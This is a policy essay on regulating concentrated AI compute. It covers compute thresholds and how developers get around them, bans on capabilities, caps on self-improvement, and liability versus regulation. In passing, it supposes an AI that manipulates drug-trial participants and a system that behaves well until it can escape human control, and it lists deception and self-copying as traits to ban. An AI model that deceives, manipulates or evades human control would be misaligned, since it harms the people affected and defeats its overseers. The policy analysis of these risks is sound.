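Training methods improve, so a later model can match an earlier one with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have effectively doubled compute budgets about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ operations to train takes only 10²⁵ after two and a half years, and a company could then build an equally capable model without coming under SB 53.

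The usual reply is to update the threshold. California's Department of Technology has to review SB 53's definitions each year and recommend changes, and the European Commission can amend its threshold. There are reasons both to raise and to lower these thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that the threshold will soon cover too much, because computing is getting cheaper and ordinary firms will pass 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047's sponsors responded to this objection by adding that the training must also cost at least $100 million, so the amount of computing needed to trigger the law can rise as prices fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they make the same danger possible with fewer operations.

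Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the compute threshold over time depends on the rule's purpose. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, they should lower it as methods improve and accept that the rule will cover more companies every year. If they fear the unknown abilities of whatever model is largest, they should raise it and let older capabilities drop out of the rule. According to the law journal article, careful developers at the frontier may have time to prepare defences before others catch up, which makes this second approach somewhat less worrying. If the statute doesn't choose between these purposes, the agency can't tell whether a change to the threshold is an improvement.

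#### Compute spent when models run

In September 2024, about two weeks before Newsom's veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It outperformed other leading models in mathematics and coding, and it did better when it could use more computing on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this weakens the case for training thresholds, because the computing used to train a model indicates less about its danger if developers can make it more capable by using more computing when it runs. They add that the much smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, still beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

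The objection is strong against a training threshold but has little force against a holding threshold, since a company needs chips to run models as well as to train them. This is probably the best argument for counting capacity. A cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second can support a few very long trains of reasoning or millions of copies of a model, and a count of training compute measures neither. However, most of the chips in a large data centre may be answering harmless questions, and a regulator who counts only capacity would have to investigate further to find out.

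#### Distillation and fine-tuning

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model gains part of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by covering some models distilled from a covered model, provided that the computing cost more than $5 million. The EU's count includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data, but may leave out the much larger number used to train the large model.

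Fine-tuning, or further training for particular tasks, causes similar trouble. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Below that amount, it would have remained a derivative of the original. But a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and no sensible compute threshold is low enough to cover it. A duty to secure the original weights would do more to prevent this than measuring the compute used in later fine-tuning.

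#### Splitting a run or a cluster

People who want to stay under a threshold will look for ways to divide what it measures. Under Biden's order, two data centres of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second each would have avoided the reporting requirement for computing clusters, although their combined capacity exceeded the threshold. The fire code deals with similar evasion by limiting the number of control areas on a floor. A compute rule could count all capacity under common control, including what a company rents from others.

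A training threshold resists this better because it counts the whole training run, however many buildings it uses. Developers can still dispute what belongs to the run. Suppose a company plans to use 9 × 10²⁵ operations but has to repeat 2 × 10²⁵ of them after machines fail. Its chips have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, but the finished model reflects only 9 × 10²⁵. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such repeated work should count, and whether a model should be covered if a covered model discovered its design. If two states answered differently, the same model could be covered in only one of them.

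The units of a compute threshold are easy to confuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047's figure as 10²⁶ operations "per second", but the bill counted total operations. If a legislature made the same mistake, its rule would cover no existing cluster, because one that fast would need about a hundred billion H100s.

#### The weak link to danger

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the broadest case against compute thresholds. Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. She pointed to small models that outperform far larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

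The two models differ less in training compute than in parameters, however. A standard estimate of training operations multiplies the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. By this estimate, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly five times as many, though Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters. Llama 3 8B is still clearly a better model trained with less compute, but it also came out about seven months later, and methods improved in that time.

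Hooker proposed combining compute with other signs of risk. The EU does something similar when it lets the Commission designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Hooker also proposed thresholds that move with the field, for instance by covering a top percentage of models. A percentage wouldn't need repeated updating, but it would lose the advance notice that makes compute attractive, because a developer couldn't know before training whether its rivals' models would push its own out of the top group.

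Hooker's criticism is right about rules that treat the amount of compute as a measure of danger. It is a much weaker objection to a reporting rule, where mistakes do little harm, than to a ban, which would stop useful work and let dangerous work continue just below the threshold.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their rule would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute, which they expect would cover between five and ten firms in the United States. The regulator could then examine everything a covered firm does that bears on risk, including dangers that a rule about finished models would miss, such as an employee sabotaging its safety systems or stealing a new training method.

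American law puts the largest banks under stricter supervision once their assets pass a fixed figure, even if they have done nothing wrong. Banking law is therefore a better precedent than hoarding law for duties that begin with size alone. The comparison is limited, however, because regulators have long studied how a bank's failure spreads through its debts to other firms.

Entity-based regulation still uses a quantity as its trigger, but it sets the threshold on a company's spending, which accountants already measure, instead of on the model. This resolves several of the objections to training thresholds, because the total includes what a developer spends on running models, failed experiments, distillation and rented chips. A company that only leases out machines might not be covered unless the statute also counted spending on hardware.

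A threshold based on a company's spending can miss a small company that becomes dangerous cheaply. Someone who steals a powerful model, or fine-tunes one that its developer has released to the public, may spend almost nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other kinds of rule will still have a role. Spending is also a poor guide to what a company is doing, since a firm can spend billions on systems that recommend films.

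SB 53 already combines the two methods. It covers developers above the 10²⁶ threshold and places the heaviest duties on those that also exceed the revenue figure. A start-up with huge investment and few sales could therefore train a very large model without being subject to the safety framework requirement. A test based on spending would cover such a company.

### A list of dangerous traits

Another alternative is to name the abilities that lawmakers fear. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that merely match human performance across a broad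 range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The bill goes further by banning anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

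These are condition triggers, and they address the danger more directly than any count of chips does. They also apply very early. Houston's ordinance requires a pile that is reasonably likely to create a hazard, while this bill covers an ability that "could lead to" a system that could then do harm, so the harm is more steps away and each step is less certain.

Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The article also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have recently improved at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research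 is debatable, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The objection is sound as a reading of the text. Supporters could answer that they want to stop the current race and that a pause works by covering today's frontier models. They would still have to explain why a model that deceives a player in a card game should be as illegal as one that helps design a nerve agent.

Violations would also be hard to prove. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are poorly understood, that experts disagree about how to measure them, and that they are hardest to detect during training, when they first emerge. A developer could break the bill's ban on developing a system with these properties before anyone has run the test that would reveal them. This matters more because, as Reason notes, the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Prison terms could reach 20 years in some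 cases.

The bill also sets a compute threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. A developer can apply this threshold before training begins, which isn't possible with the trait list. But these duties are far heavier than those the EU attaches to the same threshold, and the pause would also stop work on any harmless system that crossed it. It may be a long time before anyone has to apply the threshold, because the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill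 to ban artificial superintelligence*.

A California bill, introduced by state senator Josh Becker on 7 December 2026, would set a narrower limit on one of these traits. It would cap the share of computing power that leading developers may devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, that independent evaluators would check their monthly reports, and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the cap every quarter. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.

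The bill would limit what companies do with their chips but let them buy more. That avoids penalising a cloud company for its size, but the share of a company's chips used for self-improvement is a strange measure of danger. If the cap were 10%, a developer with 1.1 million H100s could use 110,000 of them for self-improvement, while a rival with 100,000 could use only 10,000. The larger developer could legally put eleven times as much computing power into the work that the bill is meant to restrain. It could also raise its own limit by buying more chips for other purposes, as an Indian flour mill could raise its stock limit by adding capacity.

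## Which harms of concentrated compute a regulator can wait for

Most compute rules apply before anyone is harmed. A legislature could instead let companies buy as many chips as they like and make them pay for any damage they cause. That would spare careful owners the cost of rules they don't need. It would work much better for some of the harms that people blame on huge data centres, such as noise, than for others, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

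### What decides whether to wait

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the standard analysis in the 1980s. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 working paper that became a journal article in 1984, he compared liability, which makes injurers pay after they cause harm, with regulation, which tells them in advance what to do. He found that the better choice depends on four things:

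- **Knowledge.** If a company understands its risks better than officials do, the threat of paying damages lets it choose its own precautions. If officials know more, they should set the standard.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that would go bankrupt after an accident has little reason to worry about damage beyond that point.
- **The chance of a suit.** Victims may not know who hurt them, or each may have lost too little to hire a lawyer.
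- **Administrative cost.** Courts, inspectors and paperwork all cost money.

Shavell thought the law already gets this broadly right. It mostly leaves ordinary accidents to lawsuits and directly regulates activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts part of this into mathematics. Society wants to minimise the first of these sums, but a firm that faces only liability minimises the second:

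society's cost = spending on care + chance of accident × harm

firm's cost = spending on care + chance of accident × chance of a suit × (the harm, or the firm's assets if they are smaller)

The damages a firm expects to pay match the harm it expects to cause only if a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise, the firm spends too little on care. In the model, a regulator can't tell how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe firms then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous ones too little.

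Shavell found that combining regulation and liability is often best. A moderate standard applies to everyone, and the threat of damages pushes the riskier firms to exceed it. But if firms could pay for only a small part of the harm, or would rarely be sued, liability adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard it would set if lawsuits did not exist.

Lawsuits do have a cost advantage over regulation, because courts examine a defendant's care only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator ordinarily checks compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong (Shavell 2012). That difference is large in a city with 100,000 apartments, but it matters less for frontier AI, where a well-targeted American rule might cover only five to ten companies.

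Lawsuits can also discourage useful work. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that uncertainty from court errors keeps some firms out of valuable businesses. Safety standards can encourage activity, particularly if firms that meet them face lower penalties or none. On this theory, an AI company might do better under a clear early rule than under the threat of unpredictable jury verdicts.

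For computing, whether a regulator can wait also depends on whether anyone can reverse the harm and how fast it arrives. A neighbour who wins damages from a hoarder can replace a ruined sofa, but no payment can recall a model that strangers have already copied. Speed matters because a warning helps only if officials have time to act on it.

### A precaution that the firm won't buy

As an invented example, suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and could halve that chance by spending $2 billion a year. The spending would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year. But because the firm could pay at most $100 billion in damages, it would save only $0.5 billion a year in expected liability, so it would have no financial reason to spend the $2 billion.

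| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly loss with it | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Result | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |

The firm counts only the $100 billion it can lose, so it refuses a precaution that society should want. Higher damages wouldn't help, because the firm can't pay more than it has. The table's figures also depend on the victims always suing and winning. If they did so only half the time, the firm would save just $0.25 billion.

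Some of the largest chip owners are worth more than a trillion dollars, so they could pay the full $500 billion. If a successful suit were certain, any firm worth at least $400 billion would buy the precaution. But victims have to prove who hurt them, and even a firm that could pay in full would refuse the precaution if it thought the victims had less than an 80% chance of making it pay.

A regulator could order the precaution, but it would need to know the risk precisely. At a yearly risk of 0.8%, the precaution only just pays for itself. At 0.1%, the order would make the firm spend $2 billion to prevent $0.25 billion of expected harm. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that closely. The regulator needs much less precision when the precaution is cheap. If halving the risk cost only $20 million, the order would be worthwhile even at a yearly risk of 0.008%.

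### Noise, exhaust and strain on power and water

A data centre harms its neighbours when it is in use, since idle chips make no noise and need almost no cooling. The power plant that feeds it can also harm them, and the clearest recent example is the gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies Colossus 2.

Residents of the suburb have filed a proposed federal class action against xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, over the noise. They say the plant has lowered their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies have asked the court to throw out several of the claims as legally flawed.

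A regulator can reasonably wait for noise from data centers to become a problem before acting. People can hear it immediately and know where it comes from. The owner can afford to compensate them and can usually stop the noise with barriers, quieter equipment or shorter hours. Some people will lose sleep in the meantime, but the law often accepts that.

Exhaust is harder to control through injury lawsuits. If a child in Southaven develops asthma, her parents can't easily prove that one plant's exhaust, not traffic, caused it. Shavell argued that injurers may never be sued when the damage is dispersed and hard to trace in this way. The law therefore requires an air permit before a plant operates.

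In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the NAACP's allegation that the companies installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025. By April there were at least 27 turbines, which could generate 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimates that each year they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. But its case depends on the missing permits, so it doesn't have to show that the emissions made a particular person ill.

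Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than a year. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown disagreed, ruling that the plant isn't a "mobile source", and let the suit continue. She also rejected xAI's argument that it is unconstitutional for private groups to bring such suits. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

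The Justice Department had tried to end the case, but the same court refused on 19 October. In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, a legal group that represents the NAACP, calls citizen suits "often a last resort" for communities when regulators fail. Earthjustice has an interest in saying so, but the events support its claim. A state agency exempted the turbines and the Justice Department opposed the suit, so enforcement of an early rule depended on a private organisation with good lawyers.

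It has also been slow. More than a year after the first turbines arrived, the court had ruled only that the case could go ahead. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that lasts a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be more than $1.2 billion. Only the larger figure would probably worry the owner of a data centre this size.

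Strain on power and water is easier to see coming. A site as large as Colossus 2 normally needs the utility's agreement to connect to the grid, and the utility can make the owner pay for new lines or reduce demand on hot afternoons. The request comes years before any blackout would, so it makes little sense for a regulator to wait for one. Water is similar, except that a depleted aquifer may take decades to refill.

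None of these problems requires a limit on chips. Two data centres with identical chips can have very different effects if one burns gas beside a suburb and the other uses grid power in an industrial area. A regulator can address that difference by requiring a permit for the turbines, whereas a threshold on chip holdings would treat both sites the same.

### Market power

A company with enough computing power might charge customers too much or keep rivals from competing. American antitrust law mostly applies only after misconduct. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up United States Steel because the law "does not make mere size an offence". Under later decisions, a company breaks the main law on monopolies only if it has monopoly power and gained or kept it by improper means, rather than through a better product, skill or luck.

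A 1945 case comes closer to punishing accumulation. A federal appeals court held that Alcoa had illegally monopolised aluminium, and Judge Learned Hand objected that nothing had forced the company to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". A rival of a large chip buyer could cite that passage, but courts and regulators have since become more tolerant of companies that build ahead of demand. Hand also wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly and that 33% certainly was not. Google has only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, though it could have a larger share of a narrower market, such as chips for rent in one region.

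Merger law acts earlier. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that "may" substantially lessen competition, which is something like a condition trigger, so the government can block a merger before prices rise. There is also a quantity trigger, because companies must report deals above a certain value and wait before completing them. Neither rule does much about a company that grows by buying new chips from a manufacturer, and the reporting law exempts goods bought in the ordinary course of business.

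Shavell's tests mostly favour waiting here. The injured parties are often businesses that have lawyers and can win triple damages, and the defendants can pay. But lawsuits are slow. The government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won a ruling that it was an illegal monopolist in August 2024, and got a decision on remedies in September 2025, in which the judge declined to make Google sell its browser. During those five years, the computing used to train the largest AI models grew more than a hundredfold. If AI markets settle that quickly, a remedy may arrive after the excluded rival has closed.

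Reports on who controls large amounts of computing capacity would help antitrust officials start sooner. They wouldn't justify a permanent cap, because a big stock of chips can also lower prices and let a new company challenge an established one.

### Chips withheld from others

A company can cause harm just by holding chips, if it keeps them in a warehouse while a hospital or university needs them. Shortage laws deal with this kind of harm by considering scarcity and need, and the same approach could apply to chips.

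But the owner has a strong reason not to leave chips idle. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, 100,000 unused chips would cost their owner about $1.75 billion a year in lost income, and they would lose value as newer chips came out. Leaving them idle makes commercial sense only if the owner expects to gain more than that, perhaps by delaying a competitor. A company is more likely to use the chips itself or refuse to rent them to rivals than to leave them idle. It might also reserve a manufacturer's future output, in which case it would be hoarding contractual rights to chips that haven't been made yet.

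Outsiders can partly detect idle chips, because a data centre draws less electricity when it is doing little. An owner could hide this by running useless calculations, though at some expense. Officials would find it much harder to say that a company is using its chips for the wrong thing. An AI developer will always have another experiment to run, and officials would have to judge whether that experiment is worth more than a university's.

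Ordinary lawsuits do little to relieve a shortage of computing power, since a business generally has no duty to sell to everyone who asks. But a government that finds a real shortage can reverse much of the harm by ordering owners to sell or rent out what they don't need. A university that goes without computing power in the meantime loses some months of research, which is serious but rarely a disaster. A regulator can therefore wait for evidence of a shortage, provided it already has the legal power to issue such orders and some idea of who holds the chips.

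### Dangerous models and accidents

Chips endanger the wider public when somebody uses them to train or run a dangerous model. A large stock of chips makes this possible on a large scale, but the danger depends on what the model can do, how well its developer has secured it and who can access it. The 2025 paper *Catastrophic Liability* argues that general-purpose models can pose threats through their capabilities, whatever their developers intend them for.

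Outsiders usually can't see this danger early, and developers may not either until they test the finished model. Some of the worst outcomes, such as deaths or the spread of stolen model weights, are permanent.

A regulator can wait for smaller injuries, such as when a chatbot gives one user harmful advice, because a court can order the developer to compensate that user afterward. People suing OpenAI are already asking for compensation. The case for acting early depends on the scale of the harm, so "AI harm" is too broad a category for a rule about when to intervene.

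### Political power in a few hands

The last worry is that whoever controls most of the computing power could gain too much influence over governments. Suppose one company ran the systems that a country used for its taxes, hospitals and army. It might get favourable laws without asking for them, because ministers would know what would happen if it withdrew. Its influence would come partly from holding the capacity, even if it never withdrew it.

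Liability is a poor remedy for some of these harms. In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil strongly supports AI lawsuits but accepts that nobody could bring a tort suit over election interference or the spread of misinformation. He doubts that these risks are large, but says they would need other policies. He also doubts that the threat of damages would restrain governments, which often have legal immunity and whose officials respond more to politics than to money. This is relevant to limits on compute because a cap on private holdings could leave the government as the only owner above the cap.

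A regulator can see a company's market share and public contracts, but not how much political influence they give it. By the time that influence is obvious, the company may be powerful enough to block a law that would limit it. This is a good argument for acting early, but the evidence is thin, and no research identifies a share of computing power at which political control begins.

Lawmakers have used that sort of reasoning to set limits before. In 2004 Congress barred any one owner's television stations from reaching more than 39% of American households, without requiring proof that a broadcaster had misused its reach. A holding threshold for compute could have the same purpose. It would rest on a political judgment that power should be dispersed, and its supporters would do better to say so than to present it as a measure of how dangerous the chips are. A government could also begin by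 buying its own computing from more than one supplier.

| Harm | Source | Visible early? | Can anyone undo it? | Can a regulator wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, exhaust, strain on power and water | Use of the chips and the power plant | Mostly | Noise, yes; illness and empty aquifers, often not | For noise, but not for the rest |
| Market power | Holding and use | Shares are easier to see than misconduct | Often, but slowly | Mostly, with reports in the meantime |
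| Withheld chips | Holding | Partly | Mostly, by releasing them | Until there are signs of shortage |
| Dangerous models and accidents | Use | Often not | Often not, if the harm is large | Only for smaller harms |
| Political power | Holding and use | Partly | Perhaps not | Doubtful, but the evidence is thin |

### Could lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

The sharpest dispute over waiting is about dangerous models. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replied to three scholars who had given lawsuits only a supporting role. One of them, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, has since answered at length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

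#### Weil's case for strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Weil thinks courts ask this question too narrowly. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a heavy vehicle. An AI developer that ran all the usual tests could avoid paying damages, even if it knew its safeguards were weak.

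Weil would apply strict liability, under which people who use dynamite or keep tigers already pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. An AI company would then have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of, or to delay a release when the best available precautions weren't good enough.

He accepts that this fails when the damage would bankrupt the company, so he proposes charging for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. If the same behaviour could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

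In the example of the $100 billion firm, the firm could not pay $400 billion of the harm. Suppose there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, which means a 10% chance of a near miss each year. A court could add $40 billion to the damages for each near miss. The firm's expected yearly cost would then rise from $1 billion to $5 billion, the same as society's. If the precaution also halved the number of near misses, it would save the firm $2.5 billion a year, and the firm would buy it.

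For larger harms, the method needs many more near misses. If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, each of ten near misses would need a penalty of $490 billion, which the firm couldn't pay. With a thousand near misses, the penalty would be about $5 billion. Weil likewise thinks the method could work for very large harms with a thousand warnings per catastrophe, but probably not with ten. If warnings are rare, he would consider requiring regulatory approval before models are released.

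Warnings could well be rare in the case he fears most. He notes that a more aware system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. That system would produce no near misses, and its developer would pay nothing in advance.

#### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because AI brings benefits that its developers can't charge for. He disputes Weil's view that courts ask only about routine precautions, since a court can find that an activity was too risky to carry on at all. He quotes the British judge Lord Reid, who wrote in 1951 that if cricket creates a substantial risk on some ground, "it should not be played there at all". He also argues that a developer who told a jury that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent would invite punitive damages for having released it.

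His other argument is about bankruptcy. A developer with less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model, each with a 1% risk of disaster. A disaster would cost $5 trillion under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would take everything the company has, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might escape liability by showing that it chose the safer one.

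That is right, but another of his examples shows that it may achieve little. A developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Firm's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
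| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the firm picks the basic programme. If courts would excuse any firm that adopted the advanced programme, the firm would switch, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But it wouldn't pay $200 million for the comprehensive programme, even if that guaranteed it would never lose a case. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the firm an incentive to adopt both better programmes. But on his figures, the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced one, unless the firm cares about its reputation or the victims.

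This supports his larger conclusion that neither kind of liability is enough. He also calls lawsuits "in certain respects perverse". A developer that studies its model's dangers creates documents that victims can later use against it, so a selfish developer may prefer not to study them. Toxic chemicals have long posed the same problem, but he thinks it is worse for AI because society relies on a few developers to discover the risks.

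Liability can also encourage riskier releases. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, its logs may show that an attacker used it, whereas if it publishes the weights, the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model was involved. A company that has caused a disaster may also release an even riskier product before the court rules, since only a huge profit could save it.

Ramakrishnan suggests that a statute could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or make its directors personally liable if they never hired independent evaluators. He doubts that these measures would be enough. He wants independent experts or officials to have legal power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing their risks.

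The two scholars agree more than their papers' titles suggest, because Weil also accepts that lawsuits can't handle a disaster that comes without warning and causes more damage than the responsible party can pay for. They mainly disagree about how often such disasters will happen and how much a regulator could do about them.

#### A harm trigger with a compute threshold

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, comes close to Weil's position. It would make developers strictly liable if an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations caused at least 100 deaths, serious injuries to at least 500 people, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The victims' losses could come from one event or add up over 12 months. Developers that publish a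 model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

The bill has both a harm trigger and a quantity trigger. It exempts infrastructure providers, so a company that only rents out chips would owe nothing, however many it had. Victims would no longer have to prove a defect, which would help them a good deal. But a $100 billion company still couldn't pay for a $500 billion disaster, and the firm in the example would still refuse the precaution.

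### Bans defined by their outcome

Katalina Hernandez raises a more basic objection to waiting in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Some campaigners would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez argues that a rule defined by this outcome can't apply until the damage is done, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

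This objection is decisive against a rule that lets a regulator act on extinction risk only after harm has occurred. It is less convincing against the campaigners' wording, because "could lead to" describes a risk, as does Houston's hoarding ordinance. It would again be difficult to prove the danger while experts disagree about it.

Hernandez proposes banning specific, testable steps toward the danger. Her examples, meant only as illustrations, are a model's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Violations would carry strict liability and penalties that a company couldn't treat as a business expense. She warns that vague bans would lead companies to comply only on paper, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just within the law. If AI specialists don't specify what to ban, she expects politicians to fall back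 on compute caps, which are easy to measure and to design around.

Hernandez takes nuclear arms control as her model, including its figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 of highly enriched uranium. International inspectors use these as the rough amounts that could be enough for a bomb, to decide how closely to look for missing material. The figures don't limit possession, and Japan lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium under inspection. A weight of plutonium is also more like a count of chips than a test for deception. The nuclear example therefore supports a different kind of rule from the one she wants, in which a measured quantity triggers inspection, even though she considers compute a blunt measure.

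Her central point still holds. A regulator can test for conditions that go beyond the size of the stock but arise before the disaster, and a law that names those conditions can apply in time.

### The case for waiting anyway

Opponents of early rules reply that the worst AI harms are speculative while the losses from regulation are certain. These losses are real even though nobody will sue over them. A company that spends $2 billion on a useless precaution can't spend it on something else, and a patient who would have benefited from a delayed medical model never learns that it could have helped her.

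*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) argues for lawsuits because rules that apply before harm occurs require some agreement about how large the risk is and how much to spend reducing it. AI experts have no such agreement, so Weil expects legislatures to pass rules that are either too weak to matter or needlessly strict. Liability doesn't require agreement in advance, because companies pay according to the harm that actually occurs.

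In his earlier essay he cites nuclear power as a warning, saying that regulation and a legal cap on liability together almost entirely stifled the industry, although nuclear plants have proved much safer than those that burn coal or gas. He adds that regulators at least knew how to make a reactor safe. No one can yet list the steps that would make an advanced AI system safe, so an early rule might stifle AI in the same way without making it safer. In its 2024 objections to SB 1047, Anthropic similarly told California lawmakers that it favoured "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement".

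Part of this argument counts heavily against a costly order based on a guess, such as requiring the $2 billion precaution when the true risk might be 0.1%. It also counts against a ban at a level of compute that nobody has linked to danger.

But liability doesn't avoid the disagreement about risk as neatly as Weil suggests. To set punitive damages for a near miss, a court would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was and how bad it would have been. Experts disagree on both questions, and a jury would have to answer them after hearing from the experts each side had hired. Waiting also depends on a guess about the risk, because it makes sense only if the first serious accident is small enough to pay for and learn from.

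Some of the dangers are also less speculative than others. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers can use such a model as well as defenders. A regulator can ask how securely the developer keeps it without relying on a theory of human extinction, and getting the answer costs far less than $2 billion.

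## Public nuisance suits against AI developers

In a public nuisance suit, a government can ask a court to stop a danger, whereas most lawsuits seek money after an injury. Florida included a nuisance claim in a suit over ChatGPT in June 2026, and California filed a public nuisance suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how the company tests its models. Press reports up to mid-November mention no ruling on either claim, but anyone relying on the cases should check both dockets.

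### What a government has to prove

Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that is harmful to health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property, if it interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others.

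The California Supreme Court held in 1997 that the interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. It is substantial if it causes significant harm by an objective standard, and unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct. The case concerned a gang that had taken over four blocks of San Jose, and the court upheld an order that barred its members from standing or walking together in public there. A court can therefore forbid normally lawful acts that are part of a harmful condition, so an AI company couldn't defeat a nuisance claim just by pointing out that owning chips is legal.

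The government must also connect the defendant to the harm. In a case over lead paint, ten California cities and counties showed that three companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. In 2017, the appeals court required proof of that knowledge, and making or selling the paint would not have been enough.

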